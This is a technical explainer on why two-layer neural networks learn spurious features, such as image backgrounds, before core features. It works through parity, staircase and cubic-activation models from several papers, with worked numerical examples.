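# How two-layer neural networks learn spurious and core features during training

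## The problem, the networks and the notation

A spurious feature is a part of the input that agrees with the correct label in most training examples but does not determine it. Neural networks often rely on such features and tend to learn them early in training. The standard example uses photographs of birds.

Suppose we train a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds using 100 photographs. Forty show waterbirds, 38 in front of water and 2 in front of land. The other 60 show landbirds, 57 in front of land and 3 in front of water. A classifier that predicted "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background would have an average accuracy of 95%, but it would misclassify all five photographs of waterbirds in front of land or landbirds in front of water.

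Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a real dataset of this kind, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting 95% of each type onto the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They then trained a ResNet-50, an image network already pretrained on other photographs. After one pass through the data, its accuracy on new images was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, which is close to what it would get by using the background alone. After 300 passes, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. The network learned to use the background first, and later learned to use the bird, but incompletely. Researchers have tried to explain this order mathematically in much smaller networks.

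### Features, groups and accuracy

The bird is the core feature, the part of the input that fully determines the label. Some papers call the core feature the signal or the invariant feature. The background is the spurious feature, or shortcut. Examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. The minority share, ε, is the fraction of training examples in the minority group. It is 0.05 here and can range from 0 to 1/2. At ε = 1/2, the background carries no information about the bird. At ε = 0, the two features agree in every training example, so it is impossible to tell from the training data which one determines the label.

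We code both the label and the background as +1 or −1, so that their product is +1 in the majority group and −1 in the minority group. The correlation strength ρ is the average of this product, (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. For the birds, ρ is 0.9.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over the groups of examples, usually that of the minority group. A classifier that uses only the background has average accuracy 1 − ε, which rises as the background becomes a more reliable shortcut, but its worst-group accuracy is 0 for every ε.

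A network can learn the core feature, the bird, and still score poorly on the worst group because its predictions neglect that feature. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took ordinarily trained networks and refitted only the output weights on held-out data without the correlation, a procedure called last-layer retraining. The networks' hidden features were highly competitive with those from methods designed to protect the worst group. A theory of how features grow therefore has to follow the hidden weights as well as the accuracy.

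### Why study networks this small

Anyone training a neural network can record every weight at every step, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that architecture, data and training rule interact in ways too complicated to solve. Theorists therefore study simpler settings in which they can do the calculation, much as physicists study the hydrogen atom. A network with two layers of weights is the smallest with a hidden layer that training can change. A linear model has no hidden layer and cannot compute a label that depends on the product of two input bits.

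Restricting artificial data to one core and one spurious feature lets the theorist set how much simpler the spurious feature is. In photographs, nobody can say how much simpler a lake is than a duck. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, use strings of +1s and −1s in which a feature can be the product of a chosen number of bits, called its degree. Gradient training takes longer to find features of higher degree. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, give the two features the same form and make the spurious one larger. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, pair a single spurious bit with a core feature that is the product of two bits, known as exclusive-or or XOR. Each such model captures only part of what nonlinear networks do,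 and Simon and colleagues see no framework yet that unifies them.

### The network and what it means to learn a feature

All three analyses use a version of the same formula:

f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x)

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each hidden unit, or neuron, has its own list of d input weights, w_j. It multiplies x and w_j entry by entry and adds the products to get the number w_j·x. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, and multiplies the result by an output weight a_j. The network's output is the sum of these values over all neurons, and its prediction is the sign of the output.

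Qiu and colleagues use the formula unchanged, with the ReLU activation σ(z) = max(0, z). LaBonte and Muthukumar also use the ReLU but divide the sum by the number of neurons. Deng and colleagues use σ(z) = z³ and fix every output weight at 1. Their input is divided into patches, like pieces of an image, in no fixed order. Each neuron processes every patch separately, and the network adds up the results.

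To see what a neuron has learned, take the simplest kind of input:

x = y v_c + b v_s + noise

Here y is the label, b is the background (both +1 or −1), and v_c and v_s are perpendicular directions of length 1 that carry the core and the spurious feature. A neuron with input weights w then computes

w·x = y (w·v_c) + b (w·v_s) + noise

The numbers w·v_c and w·v_s measure how far the weights point along the core and spurious features. Let +1 stand for both a waterbird and a water background, and suppose w·v_c = 0.1 and w·v_s = 2. Ignoring noise, the neuron computes 2.1 for a waterbird on water and 1.9 for a landbird on water, so it responds to the water and hardly at all to the bird. A neuron like this, whose input weights point mainly along the spurious feature, is called a spurious neuron, and one whose input weights point mainly along the core feature is called a core neuron. Training starts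 from small random weights, so both numbers are initially close to zero. The network learns a feature when w·v grows for that feature's direction v in at least some neurons.

When the core feature is a product of bits, no single direction represents it. For XOR, LaBonte and Muthukumar therefore follow the component of w along one of two diagonals in the plane of the two core bits. The sign of the neuron's output weight determines which diagonal counts as the core direction.

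### The loss and the loss weight

The margin of an example is the label times the output, m = y f(x). It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the network is more confident. Training lowers the average of the logistic loss,

ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

The slope of this curve decides how much each example counts. Its size is the loss weight,

g(m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

and it multiplies everything that the example contributes to the next change of the weights.

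| Margin | Prediction | Loss | Loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | wrong, fairly confident | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | undecided | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | right, fairly confident | 0.13 | 0.12 |

An example at margin −2 therefore counts more than seven times as much as one at margin 2. If the network in the 100-bird example has learned only the background, with output +2 for water and −2 for land, the 95 majority photographs all have margin 2, and their loss weights total about 11.3. The 5 minority photographs have margin −2, and their weights total about 4.4. The majority outnumbers the minority by 19 to 1, but its total weight is only about two and a half times as large.

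### Gradient descent and online training

Gradient descent works out how the average loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For the input weights of neuron j, one step is

w_j ← w_j + η × average of [ g(m) y a_j σ′(w_j·x) x ]

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step and σ′ is the slope of the activation. The formula shows where the correlation strength enters. Consider how far a step moves w_j along the spurious direction. Each example contributes in proportion to y times b, which is +1 in the majority group and −1 in the minority group, so the two groups pull against each other. At the start every margin is near zero and every loss weight near 1/2. If the activation's slope were the same for all examples, the net pull along the spurious direction would be proportional to (1 − ε) − ε = ρ. Along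 the core direction each example contributes y times y, which is always +1, and the pull would be proportional to 1.

In the bird example, the spurious feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, and the core feature has a correlation of 1. Correlation alone never favors the spurious feature, so if the two features are equally large and equally simple, the core feature has the stronger influence on training from the first step. The spurious feature needs another advantage to get ahead, and in the analyses it is either larger or of lower degree.

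In practice, each step uses a batch of examples instead of the whole training set. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Training is online when every batch is freshly drawn, so no example appears twice. Qiu and colleagues focus on online training and LaBonte and Muthukumar assume it throughout, while Deng and colleagues run gradient descent on a fixed training set.

Whether training reuses examples affects how to interpret low accuracy on minority groups. After 300 passes through its training set, the network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but misclassified 40% of new images from the worst group. A network that sees the same few minority examples repeatedly can fit them individually without learning a rule that generalizes. Online training rules this out because it uses each example only once, so low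 minority accuracy must mean that the network has not yet learned the core feature or that its output gives more weight to the spurious one. The number of examples used equals the number of steps times the batch size, so how slowly a feature grows also determines how much data the network needs to learn it.

### Networks that learn features and networks that act like a kernel

Gradient descent on a network does not guarantee that any neuron turns towards a feature. With enough neurons, or with a large enough factor in front of the output, a network can fit its data while each weight hardly moves, because a great many tiny changes add up. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this lazy training and traced it to a choice of scale that authors often make without stating it. Write θ for all the weights together and θ₀ for their starting values.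 A lazy network stays close to its linear approximation around the start,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Training on an example x′ then shifts the output at another input x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

This function, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. The random starting weights determine it, and it barely changes during training.

Feature learning is the opposite of the lazy regime. Researchers dispute its full definition, but according to Simon and colleagues, all agree that at minimum the activity of the hidden neurons on a given input must change from its starting value. The scale of the network's output determines which regime applies. Dividing the output by the number of neurons, rather than by the square root of that number as in the lazy regime, makes the weights move further to achieve the same fit. The extra division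 in LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula has this effect.

The distinction matters particularly for shortcuts. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, trained copies of one pretrained image network on Waterbirds. One copy trained normally. For another, the lazy copy, they multiplied the change in output by 100 and divided the learning rate by 10,000, which kept the weights almost still. They compared the copies at points where both had reached the same accuracy on photographs with matching backgrounds. Early in training, the normal copy was less accurate on the mismatched photographs, so it relied more on the background than the lazy copy did. Later the two performed similarly, with the normal copy slightly ahead. This suggests that a theory treating the network as a fixed kernel would understate how much the network relies on the shortcut early in training.

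### One set of symbols

The three main papers use conflicting notation for the majority and minority shares of the training set. Deng and colleagues write α̂ for the majority share, while Qiu and colleagues write λ. LaBonte and Muthukumar write λ for the minority share, so their λ of 0.05 describes the same split as a λ of 0.95 in Qiu and colleagues' paper.

| Quantity | Symbol used here | Deng and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | LaBonte and Muthukumar | Value for the birds |
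|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share | ε | 1 − α̂ | 1 − λ | λ | 0.05 |
| Majority share | 1 − ε | α̂ | λ | 1 − λ | 0.95 |
| Correlation strength | ρ = 1 − 2ε | 2α̂ − 1 | 2λ − 1 | 1 − 2λ | 0.9 |

Two other differences could mislead readers of the original papers. LaBonte and Muthukumar use ρ for the collection of neurons in the network, not for a correlation. They and Qiu and colleagues also define the logistic loss as twice the expression above, which doubles every gradient. This has the same effect as doubling the learning rate and doesn't change the comparison between the two features.

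## Why the first gradient steps favour the lower-degree feature

A lower degree can give the spurious feature an early advantage that correlation alone cannot. Qiu and colleagues built a dataset that let them set each feature's degree and the correlation strength separately, and calculated how strongly the first gradient step pushes a network towards each feature.

### A dataset made of bits

Each input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1. It consists of c core bits, s spurious bits and u irrelevant bits, with no overlap between the groups, so n = c + s + u. The core feature is a function f_c of the core bits, and it equals the label y. The spurious feature is a function f_s of the spurious bits.

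If every string were equally likely, the two features would agree half the time. To correlate them, Qiu and colleagues draw a string with probability 1 − ε from those on which the features agree, and with probability ε from those on which they disagree. Drawing an agreeing string with probability ρ, and any string at all otherwise, gives the same distribution. Many of their experiments use ε = 0.1, which makes ρ 0.8. On average, eight strings in ten are then chosen to agree, and one of the other two disagrees.

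The core bits and the spurious bits are each uniformly random on their own, but the two sets are correlated.

### Parity, and why difficulty means training time

In the theory, both features are parities. The parity of a set of bits is their product, so it is +1 when the number of −1s is even. For example, (+1, −1, −1, +1) has parity +1, and (+1, −1, −1, −1) has parity −1. Changing any one bit changes the parity, so someone who knows three of the four bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing it.

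Parities are hard to find by trial and error. Suppose a learner guesses which four bits matter and gets three right. Its predictions will be correct half the time, the same as if it had got none right, so it can't tell from its accuracy that it is close.

Whether a parity is "complex" depends on the learning method. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the k relevant bits among n. If the labels have no errors, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds those bits quickly. But gradient training uses only averages over examples, and nearly all such averages are uninformative for a parity. Any method that relies on noisy averages needs on the order of n^k of them. Qiu and colleagues therefore measure a feature's complexity by how long gradient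 training takes to learn it. Earlier work used other measures, such as the amount of noise on a feature or the number of straight segments needed to separate the two classes.

Barak and colleagues also trained 15 kinds of network on parities of degree 2, 3 and 4 among 10, 20 or 30 bits. Every kind solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials, for at least one learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, the number of bits, with an exponent proportional to the degree. In most runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then jumped, but the weights on the relevant bits grew steadily during the plateau. A small bias in the early gradients can therefore determine what a network learns long before it affects the accuracy.

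### Deriving the first push

Qiu and colleagues, following Barak and colleagues, initialise the neurons in pairs that cancel, so the network's output starts at exactly 0 on every input. For example, a neuron whose input weights and output weight all start at 1 is paired with one that has the same input weights but an output weight of −1. Since the output is 0, every margin is 0 and every example has the same loss weight.

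The slope of the ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. This neuron is on when its bits add up to more than 0, that is, when most of them are +1. We take n to be odd so that there are no ties, and write Maj(x) for the majority value, +1 or −1. The first gradient step then changes the weight on bit x_j in proportion to

average of [ y x_j (1 + Maj(x)) / 2 ]

The average runs over the whole distribution, as if the batch were infinitely large. Four steps turn it into a formula.

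1. **Remove the correlation from the data.** The recipe for drawing strings multiplies the probability of each one by 1 + ρ f_c f_s, compared with uniform drawing. The label is f_c, and f_c × f_c = 1. Averaging y times some quantity over the correlated data is therefore the same as averaging (f_c + ρ f_s) times that quantity over uniformly random strings. For the first step, the network might as well be learning the sum of the core feature and a weakened copy of the spurious one.

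2. **Multiply by the bit.** If x_j is a spurious bit, it already occurs in f_s. Since x_j × x_j = 1, it cancels, and x_j f_s is a product of s − 1 bits. It does not occur in f_c, so x_j f_c is a product of c + 1 bits. For a core bit, the products have c − 1 and s + 1 bits. For an irrelevant bit, they have c + 1 and s + 1.

3. **Average against the majority.** A product of bits averages to zero over random strings, so the constant 1 in (1 + Maj(x))/2 contributes nothing. What remains is half of ξ_k, the average of Maj(x) times a product of k bits. This is called a Fourier coefficient of the majority function. It depends only on how many bits are in the product, because every bit has the same influence on a majority.

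4. **Compare with the irrelevant bits.** A neuron finds a feature when the weights on that feature's bits stand out from the rest, so we subtract the push on an irrelevant bit.

| Bit | Push from the first step | Gap from an irrelevant bit |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | ½(ρ ξ_{s−1} + ξ_{c+1}) | (ρ/2)(ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1}) |
| Core | ½(ξ_{c−1} + ρ ξ_{s+1}) | ½(ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1}) |
| Irrelevant | ½(ρ ξ_{s+1} + ξ_{c+1}) | 0 |

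The right-hand column is the first lemma of Qiu and colleagues, except that their version has a minus sign because descent moves against the gradient. Correlation strength enters as it did for equally simple features. The bracketed terms are new and depend on degree.

The lemma assumes that the degrees s and c are even. Flipping every bit of a string flips its majority but leaves the product of an even number of its bits unchanged, so ξ_k is zero for every even k. When s and c are even, every coefficient in the table has odd k and is nonzero.

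### Why the coefficients shrink

The first coefficient, ξ_1, measures how well a single voter predicts the result of an election. With 21 voters it is about 0.176, so each voter is on the winning side 59% of the time. A product of three votes is a much worse predictor, because reversing any one of the three always reverses the product but rarely reverses the result.

A counting argument shows that larger products must do worse still. For any function with values ±1, the squares of its Fourier coefficients add up to 1. All products of k bits have the same coefficient here, so its square is at most 1 divided by the number of such products. With 21 bits, there are 1,330 products of three bits and 293,930 products of nine.

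Barak and colleagues show that, for even k, going from k − 1 bits to k + 1 bits multiplies the size of the coefficient by exactly (k − 1)/(n − k). With 21 bits, the successive factors are 1/19, 3/17, 5/15, 7/13 and 9/11. *Searching for Regularity in Bounded Functions* (2022) uses the product of such factors to show that ξ_k is at most (k/n)^((k−1)/2) times ξ_1. When n is large and k is small, every two extra bits shrink the coefficient by a factor on the order of n.

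The factors exceed 1 once k is more than about half of n, so the coefficients grow again from there. Qiu and colleagues describe ξ_k as steadily decreasing in k, which is right only for features that use up to about half of the bits.

### An example with 21 inputs

Qiu and colleagues give no numerical values for these gaps, so the figures below come from putting particular degrees into the exact formula. They use s = 4 and c = 10, the degrees in the main parity experiment, with 7 irrelevant bits added to make 21 in total.

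| Number of bits, k | 3 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ_k | −0.00927 | +0.00164 | +0.00029 | −0.00024 |

The coefficients alternate in sign, so subtracting neighboring ones adds their sizes. The spurious bracket, ξ_3 − ξ_5, is about 0.0109 in size, and the core bracket, ξ_9 − ξ_11, is about 0.00053. Only these sizes matter for the comparison, because a bracket's sign determines whether a weight rises or falls in this neuron, and the same weight moves the opposite way in the neuron's twin.

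The spurious bracket is about 20 times as large as the core one, so the spurious gap is larger than the core gap once ρ exceeds about 0.05, or a minority share just under 0.48. If the two features in the bird photographs were parities of these degrees, a background that matched the bird in 53 photographs out of 100 would be enough to make the spurious gap larger. At ρ = 0.8, the first step separates the spurious bits from the irrelevant ones about 16 times as strongly as it separates the core bits from them.

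The threshold rises quickly as the degrees approach each other. With the core degree still at 10 and 21 inputs in all:

| Spurious degree | Size of the spurious bracket | Spurious gap is larger when ρ exceeds | Equivalent minority share, below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.003 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 0.0109 | 0.049 | 0.476 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 0.24 | 0.378 |
| 8 | 0.00084 | 0.64 | 0.182 |

If the two features have equal degree, the first gradient steps would favour the spurious one only if its correlation ρ were above 1, which is impossible. A spurious feature of degree 8 needs a fairly strong correlation to be favoured, and one of degree 2 needs almost none.

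Qiu and colleagues suggest that this threshold partly explains why, in their experiments, core learning slows sharply only once the majority share passes about 0.8. That seems doubtful for degrees 4 and 10, since the first-step threshold is a majority share of about 0.52. Their other suggestion, that spurious neurons become hard to unlearn when the correlation is high, does not depend on the first step.

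### From one step to a trained network

A larger initial gradient is not enough to show that the network learns the feature, so Qiu and colleagues adapt a theorem that Barak and colleagues proved for a single parity with no spurious feature. The theorem uses layer-wise training, which trains the two layers one after the other.

The first stage is a single gradient step on the hidden weights. Barak and colleagues use a batch of roughly n^k examples, large enough for the measured gradient to be close to the true average. The same step removes the starting weights, leaving only the gradient. After this step, neurons whose random starting signs happened to line up have nearly equal weights on the k relevant bits, and these weights are much larger than the others. Such neurons are rare, so the network needs a width of at least about k × 2^k.

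The second stage freezes the hidden weights and trains only the output weights. Each useful neuron now responds to the number of −1s among the relevant bits. The neurons have different biases (constants added inside the activation), so they switch on at different counts. A suitable weighted sum of their ramp-shaped outputs alternates between +1 and −1 as the count increases, which gives the parity. With the hidden layer fixed, finding the output weights is a convex problem (every local minimum is a global one), so standard results guarantee that SGD will solve it.

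In the version for spurious data, Qiu and colleagues also set to zero, after the first step, every weight whose gradient is smaller in magnitude than average, which leaves only the weights on the spurious bits. They conclude that when c is much larger than s, layer-wise training learns the spurious parity with n^{O(s)} examples and steps. This bound depends on the degree of the spurious feature, so making the core feature harder does not delay learning the spurious one.

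Their bound also divides by the majority share, 1 − ε, which is hard to accept as stated because the bound stays finite at ε = 1/2, where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label. The gap in their lemma is proportional to the correlation ρ, and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. The number of examples needed should therefore grow like 1/ρ² as the correlation weakens.

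Ordinary training follows the predicted order. Qiu and colleagues trained a network of 100 hidden neurons online, updating both layers together, with a spurious parity of degree 4, a core parity of degree 10 and ε = 0.1. The network's predictions matched the spurious parity completely before it had learned the core parity.

Layer-wise training leaves out much of what happens in such a run, but some of the omissions look harmless. The theorem requires starting weights of exactly ±1 and enormous batches, whereas Barak and colleagues trained networks successfully from other starting weights and with batches as small as one example. During ordinary training, they measured gaps within a small constant factor of those for the majority function, and the gaps tended to grow as training continued. The all-ones neuron is therefore less artificial than it looks, although these measurements involved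 no spurious feature.

Freezing the hidden layer is a more serious simplification. Barak and colleagues constructed a case with a deeper network in which training the layers one at a time does no better than guessing, while training them together reaches nearly perfect accuracy. With spurious data, the hidden weights are also updated only once, when all loss weights are equal. As the network learns the spurious feature, the loss weights of the two groups diverge, which changes every later gradient on the core bits. A theorem that stops updating the hidden layer after one step cannot describe this effect, and it does not show that the network ever learns the core feature.

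Qiu and colleagues left a complete analysis of training to future work. LaBonte and Muthukumar have since given one that does not assume layer-wise training, for a spurious bit and a core feature of degree 2. They built on an earlier proof for XOR alone, but report that their argument differs from it almost from the start because the two features interact.

### Staircase functions and overlapping phases

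With two parities of very different degree, training has a clear spurious phase followed by a core phase. Other features of the same degrees need not behave this way, because degree is not the only thing that makes a feature hard to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three bits:

z₁z₂z₃  and  z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

Both functions have degree 3, and any method that fits fixed features, such as a kernel method, needs on the order of n³ examples to fit either one. A two-layer network that learns features can fit the second with a number of examples proportional to n, but it needs more than that to fit the first.

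The second function is a staircase, meaning that each term adds one new bit to the term before it. This helps because the weights can grow one after another. Suppose the weights on all three bits start at zero. The term z₁ gives the first weight a nonzero gradient immediately. The term z₁z₂ gives the second weight a gradient proportional to the average of z₁ times the slope of the activation. This average is zero while the first weight is zero, because the slope is then the same for both values of z₁. Once the first weight has grown, the slope varies with z₁ and the second weight begins to move. The third follows in the same way. If the function is z₁z₂z₃ alone, all three gradients are zero at the start, so none of the weights begins to grow.

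Abbe and colleagues generalised this to a condition called the merged-staircase property. A function has this property if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. The property is necessary for learning with a number of examples proportional to n. It is also sufficient except in special cases, such as functions whose symmetry keeps two weights equal when they need to differ. In a simulation with 100 inputs and a staircase of four terms, the network learned the terms one at a time, in order of degree.

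Learning a low-degree term helps a network learn a higher-degree one only when the two share bits. In Qiu and colleagues' data, the spurious and core features use separate bits, so learning a spurious parity of degree 4 does not help the network learn a core parity of degree 10.

A label has to be +1 or −1, so Qiu and colleagues use a threshold staircase, which is +1 when the sum of the terms is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. For the bits (+1, −1, −1), the terms are +1, −1 and +1, which add up to 1, so the feature is +1. The threshold staircase is a majority vote among its terms, which behave like independent coin flips on random strings. With three terms, the first term, which is a single bit, agrees with the feature 75% of the time. By contrast, no single bit of a parity of degree 2 or more helps predict the parity's value by itself.

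Core and spurious staircases grow together because training can detect the first bit of each from the start, and almost equally well. In their main staircase experiment, Qiu and colleagues use a spurious feature of degree 7, a core feature of degree 14 and ρ = 0.8. With these values, the formula for a majority vote gives the first spurious bit a correlation of 0.25 with the label and the first core bit a correlation of 0.21 (these two figures are not from the paper). The correlations are close even though the core feature has twice the degree. With the parities of degree 4 and 10, by contrast, the first step favored the spurious bits by a factor of 16.

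The network then learns the higher-degree terms of each staircase, building on its first bit. Qiu and colleagues tracked the individual terms during training and found that the network fitted both functions from low degree to high. It began learning the low-degree terms of the core feature before it had finished learning the high-degree terms of the spurious one. How much of each feature it had learned at a given time depended on their relative complexity and on the correlation strength.

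Qiu and colleagues regard staircases as closer to real data than parities, because staircase loss curves look more like those of networks trained on real datasets. But the standard benchmarks resemble the parity case. In Waterbirds and colored handwritten digits, the spurious feature is so much simpler than the core feature that the network's reliance on it spikes early. When Qiu and colleagues built images with a harder spurious feature, using cats and dogs as the core feature and trucks and cars as the spurious one, training did not divide cleanly into phases. A distinct spurious phase therefore depends on a large gap in difficulty between the two features, as do methods that look for minority examples among a network's early mistakes.

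## How a difference in size compounds when neurons have cubic activation

A network can learn a spurious feature faster than the core feature, even when the spurious feature is no simpler, if it is larger. This happens in the model of Deng and colleagues, where each feature is a single fixed direction. With a cubic activation, a moderate difference in size lets the network learn the larger feature almost completely while the other stays close to its random starting value.

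### An input made of patches

Each patch of the input is a list of d numbers. One patch holds the core feature and equals β_c y v_c, where y is the label. Another holds the spurious feature and equals β_s b v_s, where b is the background. The positive numbers β_c and β_s are the sizes of the two features, so a small bird in front of a wide lake would have a small β_c and a large β_s. The remaining patches contain only Gaussian noise. The analysis uses three patches, so only one is noise.

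The network is convolutional, meaning that each neuron applies the same weights to every patch, so the order of the patches doesn't affect the output:

f = Σ_j Σ_p (w_j · patch p)³

A neuron with weights w has projections q_c = w·v_c and q_s = w·v_s onto the core and spurious features. Its response to the core patch is (β_c y q_c)³, which equals y β_c³ q_c³ because y is +1 or −1. Its response to the spurious patch is b β_s³ q_s³. When q_c is positive, the core response pushes the output towards the correct label for both classes, so the network can work with every output weight fixed at 1.

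The features occupy separate patches, so the cubic activation never multiplies one by the other. Each feature affects the other's growth only through the loss weights.

### Why growth depends on the square of the projection

The slope of z³ is 3z². In the gradient step, an example with loss weight g changes the core projection in proportion to

g × y × 3(β_c y q_c)² × β_c y = 3g β_c³ q_c²

Two of the three factors of β_c come from the slope of the activation, and the third comes from the patch itself. The spurious projection changes in the same way, except that the sign is positive for majority examples and negative for minority examples. At the start every loss weight is about 1/2, so averaging over the training set gives

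q_c ← q_c + (3/2) η β_c³ q_c²

q_s ← q_s + (3/2) η ρ β_s³ q_s²

Both equations have the form

x_{t+1} = x_t + ηA x_t²

where x_t is the projection after t steps and A is a constant that depends on the feature's size and correlation. Doubling a feature's size makes A eight times as large. Doubling the projection makes the next step four times as large, so a feature that gets slightly ahead also starts to grow faster.

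The square of a projection is positive even when the projection is negative, so a negative projection rises towards zero, slowing as it approaches. About half of the neurons start with a negative projection onto any given feature and contribute little to learning it. The network learns the feature through the neurons with the largest positive starting projections.

If each step is small, we can replace the recurrence with the differential equation dx/dt = ηA x². Then 1/x falls at the constant rate ηA, which gives

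x = 1 / (1/x₀ − ηAt)

This expression becomes infinite at t = 1/(ηA x₀). Suppose two features both start at x₀ = 0.1, one with A = 1 and the other with A = 0.5:

| Learning rate × steps, ηt | Projection with A = 1 | Projection with A = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.182 |
| 9.9 | 10.000 | 0.198 |

The two features are similar in size for the first half of this period. By the end, one is about 50 times as large as the other, although its constant is only twice as large.

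If r is the ratio of the smaller constant to the larger, the slower feature has reached only x₀/(1 − r) when the faster one becomes infinite. With r = 0.5, it has doubled, whether it started at 0.1 or 0.0001. Smaller starting weights therefore produce a wider gap. With r = 0.9, the slower feature grows tenfold, so starting weights have to be very small for the faster one to become clearly larger.

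The difference compounds because the cubic activation makes each step depend on the current projection. If the steps did not depend on the projection, a feature with half the rate would always have moved half as far as the other. Exponential growth, which LaBonte and Muthukumar find for the spurious feature in their ReLU network, lies between cubic activation and constant steps.

The formula describes growth only until β times the projection is near 1. By then, the feature's contribution to the output is also near 1 and most margins are clearly positive. The loss weights therefore shrink and growth slows, so the projection stays finite.

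### The theorem and its time horizon

The main theorem of Deng and colleagues covers the first

T₀ = Θ̃(1 / (η β_s³ σ₀))

steps of gradient descent. Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the random starting weights, and Θ̃ means "up to constant factors and powers of log d". This is the time 1/(ηA x₀) from the differential equation, with β_s³ in place of A and σ₀ in place of x₀. The correlation ρ does not appear because the proof treats it as a constant.

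Up to the same kind of factors, every step in this period satisfies these bounds for every neuron:

| Projection | Each step adds at least | Each step adds at most |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious, q_s | η ρ β_s³ q_s² | η (1 − ε) β_s³ q_s² |
| Core, q_c | η (1 − ε) β_c³ q_c² | η β_c³ q_c² |

After T₀ steps, with high probability, the largest spurious projection in the network is at least on the order of 1/β_s. The largest core projection is still on the order of σ₀, its size at the start. The spurious term then dominates the output, so the prediction is b and worst-group accuracy is 0.

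The proof requires the two growth rates to be far apart. It uses a lemma from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) about two sequences that each grow at every step by a constant times the square of their current value. If the sequences start at similar values and the second has a vanishingly small constant, the second is still near its starting value when the first reaches a fixed level. To apply the lemma, Deng and colleagues assume that β_c³ shrinks towards zero as the dimension d grows, while ρβ_s³ does not. Following earlier work, they also assume that no neuron begins to fit the noise patches during this period.

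The lower bound on spurious growth is doubtful near the end of the period if the minority is large. Suppose the spurious feature alone gives majority examples a margin of m and minority examples a margin of −m. Their loss weights are then g(m) and 1 − g(m), and the net pull along the spurious direction is proportional to

(1 − ε) g(m) − ε (1 − g(m)) = g(m) − ε

This reaches zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 3.9 for a minority share of 2% but only 0.4 for a share of 40%. In the second case, spurious growth stops while the stated lower bound is still positive. The conclusion about the final size of the spurious projection still holds, because the contribution to the margin is cubic in the projection. If a single neuron carries the feature, a margin of 0.4 requires a projection of about 0.74/β_s, which is still on the order of 1/β_s.

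### How much larger the spurious feature must be

To find out which datasets lead to spurious dominance, Deng and colleagues compare the slowest spurious growth that their bounds allow with the fastest core growth. The spurious feature comes first if

β_c³ < ρ β_s³

It must therefore be larger than the core feature by a factor of more than 1/ρ^(1/3). The cube root makes the required advantage small unless the correlation is weak:

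| Minority share, ε | Correlation strength, ρ | Size advantage needed with cubic activation | Size advantage needed with linear activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 3.6% | 11% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 26% | 100% |
| 40% | 0.20 | 71% | 400% |

When the minority share is 50%, the two groups cancel out, so ρ is zero and no advantage is large enough. Deng and colleagues use this in a method that begins training on balanced data.

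The last column comes from replacing z³ with z in the same model. The slope is then constant, so the projections grow in proportion to β_c and ρβ_s, and the spurious projection grows faster only if ρβ_s > β_c. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove a result with a condition of the same form for networks in the lazy regime. Under that condition, the average margin over random starting weights is positive for majority examples and negative for minority examples for some initial period. They do not specify how to measure a feature's strength, so the percentages in the table do not carry over to their result. Compared with the linear activation, the cube lowers the size advantage that the spurious feature needs and turns a small lead into a very large one.

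Near the threshold, chance can decide which feature takes off first, so the condition is less exact than the table suggests. With a minority share of 2%, a spurious feature that is 5% larger than the core feature has a growth constant only 11% larger. A feature takes off after a time of 1/(ηA x₀), so the core feature would take off just as soon if its largest starting projection were 11% larger. In a network with 40 neurons, the largest of the random starting projections typically varies by about a fifth from one run to the next. The theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes a very small β_c³.

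### The range that neither result covers

Deng and colleagues require β_c > β_s for the network to learn the core feature first. They get this condition by comparing the slowest core growth with the fastest spurious growth. The factor 1 − ε appears in both bounds and cancels.

Neither result applies if the spurious feature is larger than the core feature, but by less than the table requires. This gap covers spurious features up to 1.4% larger when the minority share is 2%, and up to 71% larger when it is 40%.

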